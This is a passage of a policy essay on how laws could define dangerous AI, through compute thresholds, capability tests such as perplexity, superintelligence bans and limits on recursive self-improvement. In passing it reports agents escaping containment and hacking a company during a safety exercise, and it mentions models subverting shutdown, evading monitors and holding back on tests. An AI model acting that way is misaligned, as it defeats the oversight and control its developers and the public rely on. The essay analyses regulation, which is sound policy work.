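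MIRI's draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s need 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. A developer who stayed below the cluster limit could therefore carry out a run that ought to be monitored, but could hardly complete a prohibited one. The lower limit on further training is there because somebody might add dangerous abilities to an existing model with much less computation than its original training took.

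### How well operations predict danger

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. They argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Developers can estimate the total before training, when there is no finished model to test. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts nearly everybody without an official having to examine their work.

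A threshold therefore does well on foresight but less well on inspection at present, because governments mostly rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the regulatory regimes it examined had an independent technical way to check these reports. Signatories of an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* ask the EU to build one.

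The strongest objections to counting operations are that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and that it changes quickly. The computer scientist Sara Hooker raised both in 2024. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. By the 6 × P × D formula, training Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training the Llama model took 7.2 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many. Researchers can predict fairly well how extra computation will improve a model's guesses about the next word, but Hooker points out that they are much worse at predicting which abilities will appear.

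Training methods keep getting more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that trend continued, a developer in December 2026 could use about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when Biden signed the order. The plausible range implies a saving of anywhere from 7-fold to 190-fold, and even a 7-fold saving is enough to take a model from well above a threshold to well below it.

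Some of the gain comes from distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its R1 model, to fine-tune several smaller models. One with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and programming. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's total includes the operations used to write the examples, if the examples are not public, but not those used to train R1. Without this exclusion, a model's total would include the total of every model whose outputs it had learned from, and a student's project could count as frontier training. But the exclusion also means that a capable model can have a low total because most of the computation behind its abilities was used to train another model, by the same developer or a different one.

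In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord raised a different problem. Developers increasingly use computation for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. A trained model can often give better answers if it works on a problem for longer or makes many attempts. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computation. The extra computation didn't change the model's weights, so it didn't add to the training total. Two users of the same model may therefore have systems of very different ability that fall on the same side of every legal threshold.

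Ord also considers inference inside a company, where a developer can have a model work for a long time on hard problems, train the next version to give those answers quickly, and repeat the process. The Commission would count the computation spent producing the answers because they are synthetic data, but SB 53 does not specify whether it counts. The question will matter most if companies automate more of their own research, because much of the work would then be inference by existing models. The Miotti and Aguirre proposals limit computing speed as well as training, which would also restrict inference.

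These objections weigh more heavily against a ban than against a reporting duty, because missing a dangerous model does more damage under a ban. But computation still matters, because the largest companies can use efficient methods too, and a company that combines them with 10²⁶ operations will usually get a stronger model than one that has only 10²⁴. A high threshold is therefore fairly good at finding the models likely to reach a new ability first, but worse at finding everybody who reaches the same ability later.

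### Using the count as a filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. They recommend using a threshold as a first filter to select models for closer examination, but think it should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, compute thresholds are likewise most useful as an initial measure, and later decisions would depend on tests of what a model can do.

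The EU's presumption works roughly like this, since a company can contest it and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. To use the second power, the Commission needs officials who look for such models. In February 2026 it gave lower priority to new rules on the criteria for designation, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). For now, most models will probably be classified by their operation count.

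A prohibition cannot use a filter in quite the same way, because closer examination would come after the forbidden act. A legislature could ban unlicensed training above the threshold and have officials examine the developer's plans and earlier models before granting a licence. MIRI's draft does not offer licences above 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold alone determines what is prohibited there.

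### Which way to move the threshold

Another reply to the critics is that officials can revise the number. In April 2025 about 30 public models had passed 10²⁵ operations, but only two had passed 10²⁶, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). It forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
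| 10²⁵ | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ operations and review it periodically. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, but the AI Act contains no formula or timetable for doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. In April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens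 more models were expected to exceed the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. The EU's law defines the relevant abilities by comparison with "the most advanced models", so its threshold should rise as the leading models grow. A threshold meant to prevent a fixed danger, such as a model that can help to make a biological weapon, should fall, because each year developers can reach the same ability with less computation. The growing number of models above 10²⁵ operations means that the threshold is out of date if its purpose is to identify the most advanced models, but if its purpose is to prevent a fixed danger, the growth may mean that the danger is spreading.

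A ban makes sense only on the second view, but on that view the threshold can be lowered only so far. If efficiency kept doubling every eight months, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² in about four and a half years to keep prohibiting the same ability. A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to escape monitoring under the draft, could perform 10²² operations in 18 days. The draft tries to delay this by also restricting research into more efficient training, but that category of behaviour needs its own definition and is much harder to count than operations. Without such a restriction, a limit on training could become impossible to enforce, as the old export limits on computers did once ordinary machines were powerful enough for the dangerous use.

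Hooker suggests replacing fixed thresholds with relative ones, such as a percentile of current models. Companies would not know exactly where the threshold was until they knew what their competitors had trained. It would also rise as the leading models used more computation, so a percentile suits disclosure rules better than a ban.

California's review clause at least sets criteria for a good definition. In its yearly recommendations, the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed that power before passing the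 bill.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier AI rules to companies rather than individual models. The rules would cover a company if, for example, it spent more than a certain amount on AI research each year. Officials would not have to decide which fine-tuning run belonged to which model, or whether a distilled model should inherit its parent's operation count. The rules could also cover what a company does with a model before releasing it, including using it for research.

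California and New York combine the two approaches. Their heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that New York's legislature originally set the threshold at more than $100 million in spending on computation, because most AI developers did not yet have much revenue. Switching to a revenue test made the law narrower, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on computation and sells nothing would have been a large developer under the old test but is not under the new one. Spending is the better criterion for a rule about dangerous training because it pays for the chips.

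A company test can identify who needs supervision, but a ban has to specify what the company may not do. The test also doesn't cover small organisations, which are becoming more capable as efficiency improves and developers publish model weights. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

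## Define the danger by measured ability

Legislators worried about what AI can do could write the ability into the law instead of inferring it from the number of operations used in training. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A ban on single training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of those models.

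If a prohibition defines danger by a model's measured ability, a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. But somebody has to choose the tests, and developers can run them only after a model exists.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The announcement, Sanders' office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming legislation", and the sponsors had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They did publish a summary. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define artificial superintelligence with two clauses, and nobody could develop or deploy a system that met either:

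- The human-level clause covers a system whose cognitive abilities equal or surpass those of people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to reach that level.
- The disempowerment clause covers a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining" the US government.

A new federal agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Development of "advanced" AI would also pause until the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

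A statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, describes a different ban. It covers systems that "surpass human intelligence", so a system that only equalled people would be legal. It also covers systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". Under the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, and having them would not by itself make a system a superintelligence. The developer of a model that could subvert a shutdown command might therefore be ordered to remove that ability under the summary but face prison under the statement.

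A UK bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Loose wording would have different consequences there, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. They can interpret an Act narrowly, or declare that it conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires clearly defined offences. Even after such a declaration, the Act stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it.

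### Whether the ban would cover models already on sale

The human-level clause does not specify which humans. MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, covers 57 subjects, from law to physics, which is a broad range of domains by most standards. The paper that introduced it reports that people without special training scored 34.5 per cent, and estimates that experts in each subject would score about 90. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. A model therefore outscored untrained people on this test two years before ChatGPT appeared, and a later one matched the estimate for experts.

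Sanders and Casar could reply that "a broad range" might mean most of what people do, which includes running projects for years and learning on the job as well as answering exam questions. But the clause refers to domains *or* tasks, so a system might qualify by doing many different tasks within one domain, such as programming. On an ordinary reading, models already on sale probably qualify, and the agency would then have to destroy commercial products that companies use every day. A court might decide that Congress had not intended this, as the Supreme Court did when prosecutors treated a minor burn as a chemical weapons offence, but nobody would know which models were legal until it ruled.

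Drafters could narrow the clause by naming a comparison group and a list of tasks. For example, the clause might cover a system that outperforms the median qualified professional on nine-tenths of the tasks. But they would have to replace the tasks constantly. Companies have stopped reporting scores on the MMLU benchmark because about 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors and models are already close to the highest score anyone could honestly get.

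The phrase "easily be modified" causes a separate problem. Further training costs much less than the original training, and giving a model better software tools can cost less still. If someone discovers a cheap improvement a year after a model's release, the model could become illegal even though its developer hasn't changed it.

### Testing for disempowerment

Evaluators can't test the disempowerment clause directly, because the only conclusive demonstration would be the disaster itself, but they can test some of the steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one method for biological weapons in which novices simulate the core steps, some with a model's help and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. A similar test of disempowerment might ask a model to break into a mock network or evade a monitor. Somebody would still have to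 decide which combination of successes counts as the ability to disempower humanity.

Failing these tests would not prove that a model is safe, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or the model may have held back. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure as models improve.

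A model's danger also depends on its surroundings. It cannot overthrow anyone without a connection to the outside world, but the same weights might be dangerous with internet access and a thousand copies working together. Axios reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It is unclear from the bill's summary whether the "system" in such a case is one agent or all of them, and the group might show a dangerous ability in testing that a single agent would not.

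"Undermining" the government is a much lower threshold than overthrowing it. A successful disinformation campaign might undermine a government while leaving humanity in charge. The phrase "including by" suggests that undermining counts only when it is a way of disempowering humanity, but a prosecutor could argue otherwise.

### Twenty years in prison

Casar compared the proposed prison sentence to the penalty for building a nuclear weapon without authorization, according to Common Dreams. People who build nuclear weapons know what they are building, but an AI developer might train a model for months and only afterwards find out that it matches people across a broad range of tasks. The summary does not specify what a defendant must have known. Loose wording combined with such a long prison sentence would invite a challenge for vagueness.

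A more defensible offence would depend on an official finding. The agency would test a model and notify the developer that it qualified as superintelligence, and it would then be a crime to deploy, copy or train it further. Developers would know whether the offence covered their model, and they could argue about the meaning of "a broad range" before anyone faced prison. But this offence would not punish anyone for creating the first superintelligence. Deterring that requires a definition that developers can apply before the model exists.

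### Perplexity as a limit

A numerical measure of capability might be easier to apply. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI wants mandatory "capability-based" national regulation. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the capability of developers' models be compared by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

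To calculate perplexity, a tester gives a model a text of n tokens. At each point the model sees the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on, then

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = eᴸ

L is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Lower is better for both, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Here are two invented models that read the same four tokens:

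| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.69 | 2 |

Model A is on average as uncertain as somebody choosing among four equally likely tokens, and Model B as somebody choosing between two.

OpenAI measures a model's loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. It does this after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

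Measuring loss has two advantages. It has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) concedes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It can also reveal progress that an operation count would miss, because a model that predicts text better gets a lower loss whether the improvement came from more computation or a better method. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An official watching only for runs above 10²⁶ operations might have missed this acceleration.

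The proposal is far from a rule, though. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), it does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what happens to a company that breaks the limit. OpenAI says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

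Even a company that wanted a strict limit would find it hard to choose the number. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting advanced AI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A drafter can see by comparing GPT-4 with later models that 0.76 was a significant level for mathematics, but only because a model has already reached it.

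The companies' scores are not comparable either, because each company tests its models on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Model A gave the whole text a probability of 1/256. If another model gave it the same probability but split it into two long tokens instead of four short ones, its perplexity would be 16 instead of 4, although it had predicted the text equally well. A regulator could solve both problems by testing every company's models on the same secret text and averaging over characters instead of tokens. It would need access to the versions of the models that exist straight after pretraining, which companies often don't release.

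### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks.

The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out:

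| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A similar index from the research group Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. On that index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The rate for other models was 6 points a year.

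These examples all come from 2024 and 2025, when loss was least informative. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress over that period came from later training. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit on loss would restrict today's models more than Kaplan's table suggests, but it still wouldn't account for whatever reinforcement learning adds.

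Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the measure. A limit would give them a reason to want bad scores instead of the good ones they normally want, and Kaplan argues that a developer could make the loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Testing models on the regulator's own secret text would help only partly, because the developer would still control the training. The regulator would also have to look for models that predict text badly but do everything else well.

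Kaplan also expects that if governments or companies limited only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Developers do this training in simulated environments, and a badly designed one can reward the wrong behaviour. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to develop better training methods.

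The two companies disagree less than this suggests. By Kaplan's own account, Pachocki proposed basing limits on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan accepts loss as one measure among several. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If exceeding any one limit were enough to stop a developer, distorting the loss would achieve little. But the regulator would then need a defensible threshold for each measure, and nobody has yet agreed on one for loss.

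### Measuring before the run ends

A ban on training has to apply before the training finishes, but most tests of ability come afterwards, when the prohibited model already exists. Sanders and Casar would have it destroyed, which works only if officials find every copy. Waiting until a company releases the model would be worse, because an unreleased model can already be dangerous. Anthropic's curve includes models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released, and the November model was well ahead of its best public one, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

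Loss is more convenient here because it falls gradually during pretraining. A developer can measure it at intervals and stop when it reaches the limit, much as a driver watches a speedometer. The developer can also forecast it before the run begins by training smaller models with the same method and fitting a curve such as

L = E + A / Cᵇ

where C is the number of operations and E, A and b are constants estimated from the small runs. E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. Suppose runs of 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴ operations reach losses of 1.3, 0.9 and 0.7. The excess over 0.5 halves each time, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, so the forecast for 10²⁶ operations is 0.6. If the law prohibited a loss below 0.65, the developer would know that the largest run was illegal and that it should stop at about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. A small error matters, however. If the forecast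 were wrong by 0.01, the correct stopping point could be anywhere between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 11 × 10²⁴.

Such forecasts can be accurate. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report says researchers predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation, and its success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth as much. But they could not predict every ability. In one test of whether models judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what was known at the time, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

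A forecast from small runs also applies only to the method used in those runs. Simply extending the 2022 to 2025 trend in OpenAI's losses would have badly underestimated 2026. Epoch AI calls a similar projection from its ability index a "naive forecast". Even an accurate forecast of pretraining loss leaves out what reinforcement learning will add.

Forecasts are therefore good enough to decide which developers need a licence and where a run should pause for testing, but too uncertain to justify convicting anyone. A statute could require developers to file a forecast before starting a run and make it an offence to continue after a measurement had passed the limit. That would work for loss and perhaps for success at programming, but not for the disempowerment clause, because forecasting needs a series of scores from weaker models and nobody has devised a test that would produce them.

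## Define recursive self-improvement

Operation counts and ability tests apply to a model. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a way of producing models, so a law against it has to define an activity that may involve hundreds of runs and several generations of AI. Between September and December 2026, lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento announced plans to limit RSI. Their announcements and the news reports about them describe RSI in a phrase or two, and none includes a statutory definition.

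### Four meanings

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

A more literal meaning is a program that edits itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. In 2025 researchers built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each change instead of proving that it will help. It is a coding agent that edits its own tools and instructions, while the language model inside it stays the same. Over many versions, its success rate on a set of software problems rose from 20 to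 50 per cent.

Most politicians seem to have a third meaning in mind, in which AI systems build their successors. Agents design and train a new model, which is a separate file of weights, and the new model takes over their work.

The broadest meaning of recursive self-improvement covers any AI contribution to AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers about systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They could have used a stricter definition, which requires the AI to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company, but they chose the broad one so that their question would not steer the answers.

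Five kinds of work show how far apart these meanings are:

- **Hyperparameter search.** A program tries hundreds of combinations of training settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step, and keeps the best.
- **Training on model-written data.** A company has a model write solutions to mathematics problems, discards the wrong ones and trains its next model on the rest.
- **AI-written training code.** In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on its Gemini models, had sped up part of the code for training Gemini and cut the training time by 1 per cent.
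- **An agent that rewrites its own tools.** The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example.
- **An unsupervised research loop.** Agents plan experiments, run them, train a new model using the results and hand their work over to it. The new model does the same, and nobody approves any of it.

| | Good's machine | Program that edits itself | AI that builds successors | Any AI contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
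| Hyperparameter search | No | No | No | Only if the search program counts as AI |
| Model-written data | No | Only if the model trains on its own output | Only if supplying data counts as building | Yes |
| AI-written training code | No | No | Only if writing some of the code counts as building | Yes |
| Agent that rewrites its tools | No | Yes | Only if the new version counts as a successor | Yes |
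| Unsupervised research loop | Only if the AI surpasses people at everything | Not if each new model is a separate file | Yes | Yes |

Good's definition would apply to the research loop only once AI had surpassed people at everything, which is too late for a ban meant to prevent that. The self-editing definition covers a coding agent whose underlying model stays fixed, but it can exclude the research loop.

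The broadest definition of recursive self-improvement covers the whole AI industry. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, each generation of AI systems at the leading companies already helps build the next. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected even hyperparameter search, which seems harmless, to grow into automated research, in the form of an enormous search through every choice that affects a model.

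That leaves the third definition, which covers the loop but is unclear about three of the other four cases. A drafter could make it clearer by defining "build", for example as choosing the design, the data and the training method. Two other words also need attention.

One difficulty is the word "recursive". If a model builds a successor and the company stops there, the process has not repeated. A law that required two rounds would match the word, but the offence would be complete only when the successor had started building a model of its own. A law that covered the first round would be easier to enforce in time, but it would ban AI-built AI whether or not the process repeated.

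"Improvement" is harder to define. The San Francisco Focal's account of Becker's bill refers to "more capable successors". Suppose a new model does the same work as the old one at a tenth of the cost. Most people would not call it more capable, but the company could run ten times as many copies on research with the same budget. A drafter worried about the pace of AI research should therefore count a fall in cost as an improvement. Since no general procedure can compare two programs, the statute would also have to name the tests for improvement.

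### The proposals

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own", according to the summary described in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). Both prohibitions would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

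An inspector could fairly easily apply the part of the second prohibition that covers shutdown controls, because these are usually software outside the model, and a log can record who or what changed them. The term "core objectives" is less clear. Developers do not store a model's objectives in one place where an inspector could read them, and any further training might alter them.

The criminal penalties that Stan lists depend very little on how RSI is defined. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. A prosecutor could prove that an engineer switched off a log without proving anything about self-improvement. Once the agency existed, the ban would work more like a licensing requirement, so a vague definition would do less harm. Until the agency was ready, nobody could approve anything, and companies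 would have only the vague definition to work out what was banned.

The California governor's November announcement describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) in three ways. The best-known is a model's ability to design its successor "without human input". The announcement also proposes limits on AI that can develop "more powerful versions of itself", which drops the condition about human input and requires the new version to be better. Elsewhere it expresses concern that companies will use AI to create new models in "a self-sustaining loop". A definition based on the first phrase would cover an ability, which a model could have without anyone using it, while one based on the last would cover a practice. The announcement also lists "automated AI R&D and RSI" as two things that need transparency, so it evidently treats some automated research as distinct from RSI, but it does not explain where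 the line falls.

A press release can be less exact than a statute, and the governor asked only for the power to cap recursive self-improvement. An agency with that power could define the term later, once it knew what companies were doing.

KTVU describes State Senator Jerry McNerney's moratorium as part of a package that also covers human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a pause on developing "recursive self-improvement technology". Companies can use coding agents for self-improvement, but they also sell them to banks and hospitals. If the final text refers to technology, a company might have to stop improving a coding agent it sells because its own researchers could use it for self-improvement. A pause on the practice of recursive self-improvement would avoid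 that problem.

Another McNerney measure would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. Because they would be present when a company planned an experiment, they could give an opinion on borderline cases before the work began. Legislators would have to decide whether following such an opinion would protect a company from prosecution.

Becker's bill goes into more detail, but published accounts of it differ. The San Francisco Focal reported on 7 December that the bill would cap RSI's share of computing power and make companies wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. The outlet's article the next day describes powers that the office could use only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could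 then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate that research, require that a percentage of computing power go to reducing risk, or delay the internal use of new models.

A standing cap would require every covered company to classify its computing from the first day. If the office's power instead depended on findings, it could write an order for a particular situation, and the hard part would be defining progress that is too fast. Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* describes the bill in one sentence, which is not enough to show which account is right. But it calls the bill "AI pacing legislation", and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* refers to "speed limits", so pace seems to be the main concern.

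### "Without human input"

A definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) that requires that no human give input is easy to evade. Suppose agents write a plan for a new model, and an employee clicks "approve" without reading it. A human has given input, so under a literal reading of the definition, the company is not engaged in RSI.

In a 2024 statement, Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing proposed a slightly stricter rule. As Field and colleagues quote it, no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". The full text requires "approval and assistance", and it counts creating new systems with similar or greater abilities as self-improvement. That wording would cover a successor stored in a separate file, but an employee could still approve it without thinking.

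European privacy law has dealt with the same problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions about people, such as loan refusals, when they are "based solely on automated processing". Companies could have avoided the restriction by having an employee sign whatever the software recommended. The EU's data protection authorities therefore advised that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further and held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender draws strongly on that score.

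An AI law could borrow this approach and count an approval only if three things were true:

1. The reviewer had the power to refuse.
2. The reviewer saw the plan before the run began.
3. The reviewer had enough time and information to judge it.

Logs would give an inspector some evidence of all three. If agents submit 2,000 requests a day to five reviewers who each work eight hours, the reviewers have an average of 72 seconds for each request. If they have never refused one, a court might reasonably doubt that they were actually reviewing the requests.

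But conscientious reviewers may not understand what they approve. Kokotajlo expects that if companies fully automate research, people will be like the board of a company staffed by AI and will rely on AI-written explanations. A reviewer in that company has authority and perhaps plenty of time, but the third condition, understanding, depends on whether the explanations are accurate. A legislature could require some approvals to be based on tests that people designed and ran themselves.

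Even meaningful human approval may not slow AI self-improvement. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that the feedback from AI into AI research can be strong while people stay closely involved, if they review and adopt the AI's work efficiently. A highly autonomous system can produce little feedback if its ideas fail when tested. "Without human input" is therefore a reasonable criterion for a law meant to prevent loss of control, but a poor one for a law meant to limit the speed of self-improvement.

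### A share of computing power

A cap on a share requires a company to put every job on its computers into a category. Here is an invented company's use of computing power over one month:

| Job | Share of all computing |
|---|---|
| Answering customers | 40% |
| Training the next model, with code that agents wrote | 30% |
| Experiments that agents designed and started | 12% |
| Running the agents themselves | 8% |
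| Experiments that staff designed | 6% |
| Safety research | 4% |

The company's share is 8 per cent if only the running of the agents counts as RSI, 20 per cent if their experiments also count, and 50 per cent if the main training run counts too because agents wrote the code. If the law leaves customers out of the total, these figures become 13, 33 and 83 per cent. Under a 25 per cent cap, the same work would be well within the law on some readings and far outside it on others.

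The categories also overlap. For example, employees might sketch an experiment and leave the agents to choose the details. A statute could settle many of these cases with a default, such as counting any job that an agent started unless the company shows that it belongs in another category. Enforcement would then depend heavily on the company's own records, and outsiders would need some way to check how it used its chips.

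Limiting the share of computing used for self-improvement also doesn't limit the amount. A company that stays at 20 per cent while doubling its number of chips has doubled that amount. If Becker wants to limit the pace of progress, a cap on total operations would do so more directly, although officials would have to adjust it as research became more efficient.

The proposed delay is simpler to inspect, because it depends mainly on when the company finished a model and when it first used that model to help train another. An inspector does not have to ask what each job was for. But the drafter must define "new model" carefully. Developers save updated weights many times during training, and in reinforcement learning a model's own attempts determine its next update. If each update counted as a new model, a mandatory wait would make reinforcement learning impossible. The law could start the waiting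 period when the company first uses a model for work outside its training run.

### Speed-up as a threshold

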